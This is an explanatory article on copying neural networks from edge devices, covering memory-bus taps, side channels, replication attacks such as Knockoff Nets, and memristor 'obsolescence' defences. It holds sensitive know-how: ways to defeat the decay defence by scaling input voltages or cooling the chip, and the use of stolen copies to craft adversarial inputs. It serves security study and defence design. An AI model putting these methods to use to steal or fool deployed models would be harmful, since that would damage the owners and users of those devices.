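# Copying an AI model from an edge device by observing its memory traffic

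## What an edge device exposes to someone who holds it

A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers, and what it computes depends on a large set of trained numbers called weights. A company can keep the network in a data centre and let customers send in pictures and get answers back without physical access to the machine. It can also put the network on an edge device, such as a camera, drone, car or phone, which runs the trained model itself outside a data centre and is often in a stranger's possession. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which developers train the model on a large server, compress it to suit the device's limited computing power, memory and battery, and ship it.

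Models run on edge devices mostly for practical reasons. A self-driving car has to finish its calculation within a fixed time and cannot wait for a network link that may drop out. The law may bar a hospital from sending patient data elsewhere. Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019) point out in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* that transmitting raw data can also use more power than processing part of it on the device.

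The drawback of putting a model on an edge device is that whoever has the device also has the model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) observes that no interface on such a device gives out the weights, but that the device is physically controlled by users the maker may have no reason to trust. A user can open the case and record what passes between the processor and its memory chips. They can also feed in inputs, record the outputs, and try to build a second model that behaves like the first. The model on the device is called the victim, and the one the attacker trains or rebuilds is called the copy.

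Reading what is stored on a device is sometimes easy. In July 2026 a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia killed three people, and investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times article, Ukrainian officials said that the computer had no encryption and that experts could view its terrain images and examine code showing what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. The officials did not mention copying the network. Encrypted storage would have prevented this kind of access, but a processor has to load a model into working memory before running it, and on many devices that memory is a separate chip.

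### One picture, from camera to answer

An inference is one run of a trained network on one input. Suppose the device is a camera with a small processor and off-chip memory, which sits in a separate package, so data moving between the two crosses wires on the circuit board. The memory is usually DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Suppose also that the network has about 25 million 8-bit weights, roughly the size of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

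The camera writes a picture into DRAM. At 224 × 224 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, the picture takes up 0.15 MB. The processor reads the picture and the first layer's weights, then multiplies and adds them to produce a grid of 112 × 112 points with 64 values at each. These values are called the layer's activations or, in image networks, its feature maps. Each later layer applies its own weights to the activations from the layer before it. The last layer produces one score for each category the network can recognize, and the processor passes the scores to the program that uses them, such as one that sounds an alarm or steers a vehicle.

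The processor chip usually lacks room for all of this. If it had room, only the picture and the scores would need to leave it. At one byte each, 25 million weights take 25 MB, and the feature map takes 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 bytes, or 0.8 MB. NVIDIA's *Customizing DLA Memory Pools and Structured Sparsity*, a manual page for the deep learning accelerator in the Jetson AGX Orin, lists 1 MiB of on-chip memory (1,048,576 bytes) for each accelerator core, of which the software uses half by default. The weights are about 24 times too big for even the full amount, so they stay in DRAM and the processor fetches them layer by layer for every picture. At thirty pictures a second, it fetches about 750 MB of weights every second.

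The activations come closer to fitting on the chip. One 0.8 MB feature map is too large for the default half but would fit in the full 1 MiB. However, a layer that reads one map of that size and writes another needs 1.6 MB, plus space for its weights. Software can split the work into tiles and keep some of the intermediate results on the chip. The processor writes whatever doesn't fit to DRAM and reads it back when the next layer needs it. NVIDIA therefore sets aside two regions of DRAM for the accelerator, one for weights and one for intermediate results.

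The STM32N6, a microcontroller with a built-in accelerator, has up to 4 MB of contiguous on-chip memory, according to STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU concepts*. That is enough for two 0.8 MB activation maps but not for 25 MB of weights, so the same network could keep many of its activations on this chip and read its weights across the board from external memory. STMicroelectronics describes external memory as more vulnerable than internal memory because outsiders can get at this traffic. Its accelerator includes a small cipher unit that can encrypt both weights and activations.

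The balance between weights and activations also shifts within a single inference. ResNet-50's first layer has only 9,408 weights and produces the 0.8 MB map, while its last layer has about two million weights and produces a thousand scores. Someone recording the wires would therefore see early layers move mostly activations and late layers move mostly weights. This difference matters even when the contents are unreadable.

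### How close the attacker gets

Recording the signals on those wires is one of several ways to attack a model on a device, and some of the others are easier or more drastic. Isakov and colleagues sort attacks into five levels by how much of the device the attacker can reach.

| Level | What the attacker reaches | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| API | The device's normal inputs and outputs, through its sensors, interface or network | Answers to chosen inputs |
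| Software side channel | Side effects visible without touching the device, such as how long an answer takes | Coarse facts, mainly the layer structure |
| Physical side channel | Power consumption or radio emission, measured nearby | Layer structure, some weights, sometimes the user's inputs |
| Board probing | Any wire exposed on the circuit board | Data, addresses and timing on the memory bus |
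| Invasive | The inside of a chip, after removal of its packaging | Potentially the contents of on-chip memory |

Board probing includes the use of a bus tap, which is any means of recording the signals between chips. An interposer is a tap that sits between the processor and a memory module. Isakov and colleagues assume that an attacker who probes the board leaves no trace of tampering and can send signals over the wires as well as record them, for instance to overwrite parts of memory or supply their own inputs. Opening a chip generally takes a specialised laboratory, often destroys the chip, and may use up several devices before one attempt works. A tap is thus about the strongest position available to someone who leaves the chips intact, and it adds to everything an ordinary user can do.

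A side channel is information that leaks from how a computation runs, through power, timing, emission or addresses. A physical side channel needs no contact with the board, but the attacker has to infer the data instead of reading it from the bus, and this inference has proved hard with neural networks. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who correlates power consumption with guesses about the weights, at first assuming noise-free measurements. Under those conditions, recovering the key of the standard cipher AES took fewer than ten recordings, but 200,000 were not enough for even an approximate copy of ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

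In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) credit a power attack called NNLeak with extracting full models. A year later, Qaiss and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth and complexity from an edge device. Both statements may be true, since the models NNLeak extracted may have been small. An attacker who can read an unencrypted memory bus doesn't need the statistical analysis that a power attack requires, because the bus carries the model's numbers directly.

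### What a bus tap may find

What an attacker can learn by tapping the memory traffic depends on what the maker has left readable. In the worst case for the maker, that includes the weights. Isakov and colleagues call this a simple attack, in which the attacker runs one inference and records the model as the chip loads it. The attacker still has to sort the recorded bytes into layers, but doesn't have to train anything, and the copy can contain the victim's original weights.

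Someone who can only query a model cannot be sure of recovering its exact weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using a single unit in a network built on the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the unit receives an input of 3 through a weight of 2 and passes the result on through a weight of 5. The output is 3 × 2 × 5 = 30. If the first weight is doubled and the second halved, the output is 3 × 4 × 2.5, which is also 30. The same holds for every input, so nobody can tell the two sets of weights apart from inputs and outputs alone. At best, querying produces a model that always behaves identically to the original.

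An attacker who taps the board may also be able to read activations while the weights stay hidden, either because the weights never leave the chip or because they are encrypted when they do. The attacker then collects input-output pairs, which can be pictures with their scores for the whole network, or the inputs and outputs of a single layer. A set of pairs for one layer lets the attacker work on that layer by itself instead of on the whole network at once. Isakov and colleagues warn makers to encrypt activations even if they do not care about the user's privacy, because activations help an attacker infer the weights.

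If the maker encrypts both, a tap may still record which memory addresses the processor reads or writes, and when. This is a side channel in the strict sense, although the attacker gets it with the same tap. Because layers differ in how much data they move and how quickly, the pattern can show where one layer stops and another starts. A technique called oblivious RAM hides the addresses, but Isakov and colleagues note that the timing of the accesses is still enough to reveal the arrangement of the layers. Mohammadi and colleagues also list memory access patterns among the ways to reverse-engineer a model whose data stay encrypted. An attacker who has only these patterns can learn the network's structure but not its weights.

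An attacker who can read the weights has little reason to train a model, since copying the weights is faster and exact. Training becomes worthwhile when the weights stay on the chip or cross the board encrypted, but the attacker can still see inputs and outputs. This is fairly common, since anyone holding a camera can point it at things and see its output, regardless of what can be read from the memory chips. Training a copy on input-output pairs collected from the victim is called a replication attack. Some papers call it a learning attack or model extraction, though the latter term also covers recovering weights directly. Knowing the layer structure can help, because the attacker then knows what kind of network to train.

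### What counts as a good copy

A copy made by training can be scored in two ways. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the victim, errors included.

Take ten photographs of cars, buses and lorries. The victim gets the first eight right, and the last two, both buses, it labels as lorries. Its accuracy is 80%. Now consider three copies:

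- Copy A gets all ten right. Its accuracy is 100%, but it disagrees with the victim about the two buses, so its fidelity is 80%.
- Copy B repeats the victim on every photograph, mistakes and all. Its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity 100%.
- Copy C gets the two buses right and the first two photographs wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as the victim's, yet the two models agree on only six photographs, so its fidelity is 60%.

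Anyone who compared only the accuracy figures would mistake Copy C for a perfect replica. If the victim is right on a fraction *a* of the inputs and the copy on a fraction *b* of the same inputs, fidelity can lie anywhere from *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to 1 − |*a* − *b*|. Two models that each score 90% may agree on as few as 80% of inputs or on all of them. The range is wider when the victim is weak, so accuracy is then an even poorer guide to how alike the models are.

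Both measures also depend on the test inputs. A copy may agree with the victim on nearly all ordinary street scenes but disagree on deliberately altered images. Jagielski and colleagues therefore define fidelity relative to a stated set of inputs, and use the term functional equivalence for a copy that agrees with the victim on every possible input.

An attacker needs far fewer recordings to match a model's accuracy than to recover its exact weights. In noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, exact recovery could take more than 150,000 recordings even for simple networks, while 5,000 were enough for a copy of an eight-layer network to match the original's accuracy.

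Whether accuracy is enough depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to avoid the cost of development needs a model that does the job, so copy A would be enough. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model with 340 million parameters whose hardware cost 61,000 dollars per training run. They add that finding a good design often costs more than the final training, even before counting data collection. Accuracy would also be enough for an attacker who wants to resell the model, since that is what a customer would pay for.

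Fidelity matters more to an attacker who plans to fool the victim. An adversarial input is one altered, sometimes very slightly, so that a network gives a wrong output. Such inputs are much easier to construct with the network's weights, so the attacker prepares them on the copy and then presents them to the victim. The more closely the copy matches the victim, the more of these inputs work. Copy B, with its two mislabelled buses, would be the useful one here. A faithful copy also helps an attacker find out whether a particular person's data was used to train the victim.

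Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works, in which about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers did. This gap is perhaps smaller than it looks, because an attacker typically steals a model before constructing inputs to fool it, so a defence that prevents copying would also hinder adversarial attacks.

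## The captured drone: copying a memristor chip from its inputs and outputs

Some chips keep their weights in place and never send them across the board, so a bus tap cannot record them. In *Thwarting Replication Attack against Memristor-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied how an attacker could still copy the model on such a chip, and how its maker might prevent this. Their example is a drone that uses an image-processing system for navigation and guidance. An attacker captures the drone, feeds it inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy. As a precedent, they cite a 2014 CNN news report that Iran said it had built a copy of a captured American drone.

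The article extends *Security of neuromorphic computing*, a 2016 conference paper by largely the same group. The defence in both relies on a flaw in the memory that makes the chip's answers worse the more anyone uses it.

### Weights stored as resistance

A memristor is a memory element that keeps its resistance without power. A voltage pulse can change the resistance, so a designer can set it to stand for a weight. In-memory computing uses an array of such elements to do the multiplication where the weights are stored. The usual arrangement is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memristor at every crossing. The chip applies each input as a voltage on one row. The current through each memristor is the voltage times the conductance (the inverse of resistance), and the currents in a column add up. Zou, Du and Kvatinsky (2022), in *Review of Security Techniques for Memristor Computing Systems*,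 write the current from column *j* as

*i*ⱼ = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ · *c*ᵢⱼ

where *v*ᵢ is the voltage on row *i* and *c*ᵢⱼ is the conductance where that row meets the column. Suppose a column has two memristors, with conductances of 100 and 40 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.5 volts. The column produces 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 microamperes. This is the same multiplying and adding that an ordinary processor does after fetching weights from DRAM. Conductance cannot be negative, so Yang and colleagues use one crossbar for positive weights and a second for negative ones.

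Inputs still have to enter the chip, and outputs have to leave it. Zou and colleagues add that some designs pass each layer's results through a buffer, so memory access patterns might reveal the layer structure here too.

### What the captor can and cannot do

The drone in this scenario starts out untrained. It requests training samples from a base station, which checks the drone's identity and sends the samples encrypted. The drone decrypts them and trains its own chip. After a certain number of inputs, the weights have drifted too far to be useful, and the drone needs retraining.

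Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can apply any input, see every output, and take the hardware apart to learn how it works, but does not have the training data or the weights. They consider four attacks and rule out three.

The first is to listen to the radio link, which fails because the samples are encrypted. The second is to impersonate a drone and request the samples, which fails because the base station checks identities. The second argument is less convincing when the attacker has captured a real drone, along with whatever secret it uses to identify itself. The base station would have to know about the capture, or the drone would have to protect the secret from its captor. Yang and colleagues assume that recalibration stops working after capture. If it still worked, the attacker might get the samples themselves, which would be better than a copy of the model, because a drone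 that put the decrypted samples in off-chip memory during training would expose them to a bus tap.

The third attack is probing the memristors to read the weights. Yang and colleagues consider this impossible because memristors are tiny and makers can stack them in layers, so a probe would damage the neighbouring ones. Zou and colleagues are less sure, citing a 2020 claim by Huang and colleagues that an attacker can read the weights by probing the circuits around the crossbar. They add that memristors keep their contents when the power is off, which may let an attacker read the weights through the board's ordinary interfaces. If either method works, decaying answers offer little protection, since reading each memristor once should disturb it far less than running a hundred pictures through the chip.

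That leaves the replication attack, with inputs of the captor's choosing.

### Nine hundred handwritten digits

Yang and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each picture has 784 pixels. The victim was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws boundaries between categories. An attacker would not know the victim's type, so the researchers trained three types of copy: another support vector machine; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; and a k-nearest-neighbours model, which labels a new picture according to the stored examples it most resembles.

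All three approached 90% accuracy after about 900 input-output pairs, less than 2% of the number of training pictures (50,000) in the version of MNIST they used. The type of copy the attacker chose made little difference. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, write that replication does not succeed easily without knowledge of the network's structure. Reading digits is an easy task that very different models can do about equally well, so the result may not carry over to harder tasks.

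For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the dataset's true labels instead of the victim's answers. With 900 examples it did about as well as the copies, so the victim gave the attacker about as much as 900 correctly labelled pictures would have. This is clearest for the k-nearest-neighbours copy, which contains only the recorded pairs. For handwritten digits the gain is small, because a person spending four seconds on each picture could label all 900 in an hour.

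Labels are worth more when producing them takes an expert, as with medical images, or when the maker's categories are secret. For example, a captor may have plenty of aerial photographs but not know which features the drone uses to navigate.

Yang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a copy that gives the same output as the victim, but they measured the copies' accuracy and not their fidelity, which is how often they match the victim's output. Equally accurate models can disagree on many pictures, so a captor who hopes to fool the maker's other drones can't tell from these results whether the copy is good enough.

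### Answers that decay with use

A strong or long voltage pulse sets a memristor's resistance, and a weaker or shorter one measures it. In most types, even the measuring pulse changes the resistance slightly, so after enough readings the resistance drifts to one end of its range and the stored weight is lost. Yang and colleagues call this the obsolescence effect. Engineers usually try to suppress it, but Liu, Yang and colleagues had already proposed using it against attackers in *Security of neuromorphic systems* (2016), and the later papers develop the idea.

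The journal article includes a formula for the drift. With the device values Yang and colleagues chose, the conductance in siemens after *t* seconds of reading at *v* volts is

*G* = 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ / √(32 − 15*vt*)

The conductance starts at 62 microsiemens. Reading at 1 volt for two seconds raises it to 247, about four times the starting value, while reading at half a volt for two seconds raises it only to 85. A designer can therefore make the decay faster or slower by changing the read voltage.

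If the second memristor in the two-memristor column above drifts from 40 to 50 microsiemens, the same inputs produce 45 microamperes instead of 40. In a full network, many memristors drift by different amounts, until the wrong category gets the highest score. The authorised user avoids this by having the chip recalibrated, which resets the weights, but the captor has no way to recalibrate it.

Yang and colleagues simulated the defence on four datasets. They describe Digit in most detail, a small set of handwritten digits with 64 pixels per picture, which they ran on a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. In a simple version of the defence, the error rate rose gradually from below 20% to about 60% over roughly 500 pairs. They preferred a revised version with nonlinear decay, in which the error rate stayed below 20% before 100 pairs but was above 70% by about 200. The owner therefore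 gets usable answers for a while, but an attacker who keeps querying the chip collects mostly wrong ones. They also report that the decay became more nonlinear in networks with more layers, because errors in the first layer carry over into later layers.

They then trained copies on the decaying answers. A copy's accuracy kept rising with more pairs when there was no decay, but with decay it peaked and then fell, because more and more of the later pairs had wrong labels. On Digit, the best accuracy was 85.4% with linear decay and 78.5% with nonlinear decay. These tests favoured the attacker, who could use the victim's own training pictures and the type of copy that worked best.

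The defence therefore made the copy worse but didn't prevent it. An accuracy of 78.5% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. It might be too low for someone who wants to sell a finished product, but it would still be a useful start for someone who plans to add their own data.

The evidence also comes entirely from simulated memristors and small networks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their network was simple by current standards, and wrote in 2019 that mainstream deep networks were not yet practical on memristor crossbars. In related research, *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) found that many studies of power leakage from this kind of hardware also relied on simulation, with few measurements on manufactured chips under realistic conditions.

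### An attacker who expects the decay

Yang and colleagues seem too optimistic when they argue that a real attacker would hardly ever reach the peak accuracy because they would not know when to stop. An attacker could resubmit one of the first pictures every so often and treat a changed answer as a sign that the chip had begun to decay. They could also label a few dozen pictures by hand and keep whichever version of the copy scored best on them. Someone who captured nine drones with the same model could collect 900 fairly reliable pairs by taking the first hundred from each.

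Yang and colleagues do accept that an attacker may find out about the defence, if only by watching the answers get worse. They considered four ways for such an attacker to order the inputs:

- in random order;
- one category at a time;
- with each picture as different as possible from the one before;
- with each new picture taken from the category that the chip had just rated least likely.

Going through the pictures one category at a time caused the fastest decay, because similar pictures put voltages on the same rows and so wear out the same memristors. Yang and colleagues concluded that the defence would work whatever order the attacker used.

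They also considered an attacker who tries to correct the wrong labels. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong and the attacker changes 10 at random, the chance that exactly five of those were wrong is about 0.06%. Changing the labels in which the chip had least confidence isn't a reliable way to fix the errors, because decay also lowers the chip's confidence in correct answers. Both arguments are about replacing labels, but an attacker can also discard doubtful input-output pairs, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

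All four tactics change the order of the inputs but not their strength, which turned out to be a weakness. *SCRAMBLE* (Rangarajan, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) states that the 2016 version of the defence had proved inadequate against attackers who scale the inputs or manipulate the temperature. It makes this claim in one sentence, without figures, and cites *SCANet* (Rajasekharan, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2023), which was already citable in 2021. The two papers share three authors, and *SCANet* proposes a competing defence, so it does not independently confirm the claim in *SCRAMBLE*.

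The scaling attack is nonetheless plausible given the formula above. Voltage and time appear in it only as a product, so if the attacker halves every input voltage, the chip can process twice as many pictures before it drifts by the same amount. The chip may well still give the same answers. In the two-memristor example, halving both inputs halves the current from 40 to 20 microamperes. The currents in the layer's other columns halve too, so the largest current is still the largest. Later layers can distort the result, and weak currents are easier to lose in electrical noise, so an attacker could not keep lowering the voltages indefinitely.

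Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues describe an attack that heats resistive memory cells until their conductances drift and the network makes mistakes. If heat speeds up the drift, cooling the chip may slow it down. Someone with a captured drone on a workbench can control both the brightness of the pictures and the temperature of the chip.

Despite these objections, *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) still describes the obsolescence effect as a way to keep attackers from collecting enough pairs.

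### Magnetic junctions that flip by themselves

Rajasekharan and colleagues replaced the memristors with magnetic tunnel junctions. A junction has two magnetic layers separated by a thin barrier, and its resistance depends on whether the layers are magnetised in the same or opposite directions. The magnetisation is stable in an ordinary junction, but in a superparamagnetic one it takes so little energy to flip that heat flips it at random. In *SuperVAULT*, Rangarajan, Knechtel and colleagues (2021) proposed using the same random flipping to store secret keys.

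A network with weights stored in such junctions decays unless something keeps rewriting them. As with the memristor chip, the designers assume that only an authorised user can do this. But these junctions flip whether or not anyone runs the network, so dimming the inputs shouldn't help the attacker. Because the decay limits the attacker's time rather than the number of queries, a faster chip would let them collect more input-output pairs before the weights are gone.

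Rajasekharan and colleagues describe the flipping as robust and uncontrollable, and the design as significantly more secure than earlier memristor-based ones. Temperature remains a concern because heat-driven flipping would ordinarily slow down in the cold.

Constant rewriting also uses power. Zou and colleagues address this by mixing unstable junctions with ordinary ones and storing only the significant weights in the unstable ones, so there are fewer to refresh. The designer can then choose between faster decay and less frequent refreshing with lower power use.

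### What the decay costs the owner

A memristor chip that decays with use also decays when its owner uses it. On Digit, the nonlinear version gave usable answers for about 100 pictures. At thirty pictures a second, a drone's camera would reach that limit in just over three seconds. The drone would then need its base station again, which defeats much of the purpose of running the network on board.

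The maker can slow the decay, but this helps the captor just as much. At thirty pictures a second, an hour's flight requires 108,000 outputs between calibrations, and a captor could collect that many too. That is 120 times as many input-output pairs as the MNIST copies needed. A deep network would probably take more pairs to copy than a digit reader, so the defence might still be worthwhile for a model that is hard to copy and that its owner uses only occasionally. For a drone that needs continuous vision, it is hard to see a decay rate that would be slow enough for the owner and still stop the captor.

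Zou and colleagues note that recalibrating the chip by rewriting its memristors takes energy and time, and shortens the chip's life because each memristor tolerates a limited number of writes. They also question whether the defence would work on digital memristors, which store a few widely separated resistance levels. A small drift there might not change the stored value, and Yang and colleagues studied only analogue devices. Other designs use a secret key instead of decay, including the one in Rahman and Burleson's *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (2025).

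Both kinds of decay also depend on telling authorised users from unauthorised ones. This makes sense for a military drone, which has one owner and an obvious enemy, but much less for a camera sold in a shop, where the paying customer might copy the model. Zou and colleagues point out that an authorised user can run as many inputs as they like on a chip that stays properly calibrated, and that restricting this use would make the product inconvenient. They suggest looking for protection in how makers train their models instead.

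## Knockoff Nets: training a copy of a deep network from logged answers

About 900 input-output pairs were enough to copy a network that recognizes digits. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested whether the same kind of attack would work on a harder target, a network that tells 200 species of bird apart. The attacker does not know the victim's design, its training pictures or what its categories mean. The researchers had in mind online services that charge for every answer, but someone holding an edge device can run the same attack for free.

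### Training on the victim's scores

The attacker first needs a large pool of pictures. Orekondy and colleagues used ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and about 550,000 from OpenImages, another public collection. They drew pictures at random, ran each one through the victim, and stored it with the resulting scores. The query budget, which is the number of queries an attacker can make, was 60,000 in the main experiments.

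The copy started out as a network already trained on ImageNet, whose weights anyone can download. Further training then brought its scores closer to the victim's. The gap between the two is measured by the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −Σₖ *y*ₖ · log *ŷ*ₖ

where *y*ₖ is the victim's score for category *k* and *ŷ*ₖ is the copy's. Each model's scores add up to 1. Suppose the victim gives a photograph 0.7 for bus, 0.2 for lorry and 0.1 for car, while the copy gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.89. If the copy's scores matched the victim's exactly, the loss would be 0.80, the lowest possible for this picture. Training works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over the stored pairs.

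The victims were four ResNet-34 image classifiers. The table lists the accuracy of each victim and of two copies of it. The first copy was trained on the victim's scores for the victim's own training pictures, which a real attacker would rarely have. The second was trained on the victim's scores for 60,000 random ImageNet pictures.

| Victim's task | Victim | Copy, victim's own pictures | Copy, random ImageNet pictures |
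|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of everyday object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| 200 species of bird | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

With random pictures from either collection, the copies reached 81 to 96% of the victim's accuracy. The bird result is the most surprising, because only two of the 200 species have a matching category in ImageNet. A photograph of a dog has no right answer in a bird classifier, but the victim still scores it, presumably using the same colours, textures and outlines that it uses for birds. The scores often don't describe the picture. In the 2018 preprint of *Knockoff Nets*, for example, a picture from ImageNet, which has no tomato category, scored 0.96 for tomato. Each picture and its scores still accurately record how the victim responds, which is what the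 copy has to learn.

The copy did worst on eye disease, where the victim's retinal scans look nothing like ordinary photographs. It reached 0.82 of the victim's accuracy on this task, and only 0.75 when *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) tested the attack independently.

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that recognises facial characteristics, using about $30 of queries. The copies reached 76 to 82% of the service's score. The researchers had no independent test set, so they tested the copies against the service's own answers, which they had screened by hand. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of fidelity to the service than of accuracy.

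### Where the method stands now

Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard test for new defences. *DivQAT* (2025) describes it as simple but better than other leading attacks. In *MISLEADER* (2025), copies of undefended models reached 90.2% accuracy on handwritten digits, 85.4% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 53.0% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories).

Newer attacks need fewer queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a copy with 81.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after only 5,000 queries, each answered with only a label. The attack uses diffusion models, which generate images. An earlier method, DisGuide, reached 12.6% with the same number of queries, hardly better than guessing among ten categories. A device that makes thirty inferences a second could give 5,000 answers in under three minutes.

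Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that earlier computer vision research had tested attacks only on convolutional networks for image classification. A drone or car may instead output the positions of objects or a path to follow. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that rebuild the object-detection and path-planning parts of self-driving systems from their inputs and outputs, so the approach isn't limited to classifiers. The accuracy figures above don't show how many input-output pairs it would take to copy these parts.

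### What makes a copy cheap or expensive

Pictures related to the victim's task reduce the number of queries, provided the attacker can find them. Orekondy and colleagues tested this with a pool of 2.2 million pictures that included the victim's training set. With random selection, the attacker needed 60,000 queries to reach 68.3% accuracy on birds. Software that learned which groups of pictures drew confident answers from the victim, and chose more of those, cut the number to 10,000. The software helped much less with unrelated pictures. In one of its better results there, the copy reached 57% on birds 1.5 times as fast as with random selection. For the facial service, a varied set of 98,000 faces produced copies that performed better on other pictures than copies trained with 220,000 photographs of celebrities.

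Starting from a pretrained network probably helps an attacker more than choosing pictures carefully. The downloaded weights already detect edges, textures and shapes, so the copy only has to learn from the victim's answers how to use these features. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) found that pretrained copies scored well even against a victim that had a different design and was trained from scratch. A small copy without pretraining, which learned from artificial pictures, had 17% lower fidelity when the victim was pretrained. An attacker therefore does best to begin training the copy the same way the maker began training the victim.

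Guessing the victim's architecture matters less. Orekondy and colleagues used seven types of network to copy a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, an older and quite different design. Each of these two designs could copy the other about as well as it could copy a network of its own design. AlexNet, the simplest of the seven, did worst, and the largest networks did best. The 2021 survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* adds that copying across architectures works well if both networks are pretrained.

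The copy can run in a data centre, so it doesn't have to fit within the device's memory or battery limits. An attacker who wants only accuracy can choose a network larger than the victim and may gain little from working out the victim's exact layers.

### A label against a full set of scores

The form of the answer also affects how much effort copying a model takes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) distinguishes services that return only the most likely label, those that return a probability for every category, and those that also explain the answer.

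A label picked from 1,000 categories carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. A thousand 8-bit scores take up 8,000 bits, 800 times as much. Over 60,000 queries, the labels come to about 75 kB and the scores to 60 MB. The camera's network described earlier has 25 MB of weights, so the labels amount to at most 0.3% of its size. A copy trained on labels alone must therefore get nearly all its information from its pretrained weights and the pictures.

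The 800-fold difference overstates what the attacker gains from scores. Most of the thousand are close to zero, and many are predictable from the others. Orekondy and colleagues measured the practical difference on the classifier of everyday objects:

| What the attacker sees | Copy's accuracy, relative to a copy trained on full scores |
|---|---|
| Winning label only | 76–84% |
| Two highest scores | 91% |
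| Five highest scores | 96% |
| All scores, rounded to two decimal places | 99% |

The second-highest score helps because it shows the copy which class the victim ranked second. In the bus example, a label alone would train the copy to give 1 for bus and 0 for everything else, which would lose the resemblance to a lorry. The shortfall from using labels alone stayed in the same range at every budget tested, up to 40,000 queries. The 5,000-query result on CIFAR-10 suggests that better pictures can make up for much of this shortfall, at least on an easy task.

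A camera that shows its user only the top label may still compute a full set of scores on its accelerator, leaving a program on the main processor to pick the highest. If the two parts exchange unencrypted data through off-chip memory, a tap on the memory bus can record all the scores. Some designs could keep the scores on the chip, since a thousand of them take up only about a kilobyte. But a maker cannot assume that leaving the scores off the screen keeps them from someone who has opened the case.

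### What possession changes

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists what an attacker needs for this kind of copying: a model to query, a way to make valid inputs, a large enough query budget, visible outputs, and a computer to train on. An online provider can cut off access, limit queries, and decide what the outputs contain. Tsiatsikas and colleagues observe that on an edge device, users directly control both the model and the data.

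Moving the attack to an edge device changes the query budget most. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of online image recognition at one to two dollars per thousand queries, so 60,000 answers would have cost 60 to 120 dollars. A device that makes thirty inferences a second produces that many in about 33 minutes and 2,592,000 in a day, with no provider counting them. Attackers who copy an online service may spread their queries over many accounts, a threat that *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) addresses, but an attacker who owns the device doesn't need to.

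Some attacks that are wasteful online also become practical on the device. *DivQAT* notes that attacks which generate their own query pictures usually succeed but need millions of queries. A million queries would take about nine hours on the device, whereas online they would cost $1,000 to $2,000 and probably attract attention.

*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on models that run on devices, is more sceptical. It argues that even 10,000 queries would visibly raise a device's power consumption, so a defender could notice and stop the attack. This makes sense if the attacker has secretly installed software on someone else's phone. It is much less convincing for a captured drone or a camera bought in a shop, where the attacker would be the one to see the power reading. A camera that runs its network continuously also performs 10,000 inferences in less than six minutes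 of normal use.

#### Recording ordinary use

An attacker with a tap doesn't have to send any queries. They can record each picture and its scores as the device runs normally, if both cross the board unencrypted. At 0.15 MB per picture, a full day of input takes up about 390 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk.

These pictures come from the task the victim was built for, so they are more relevant than random photographs, but many are nearly identical. A camera overlooking a car park may record 2.6 million frames in a day, yet if the scene changes noticeably only every ten seconds, those frames contain just 8,640 different views. Rare categories may never appear. Someone recording a military drone on test flights over farmland, for example, might learn little about how it recognises tanks.

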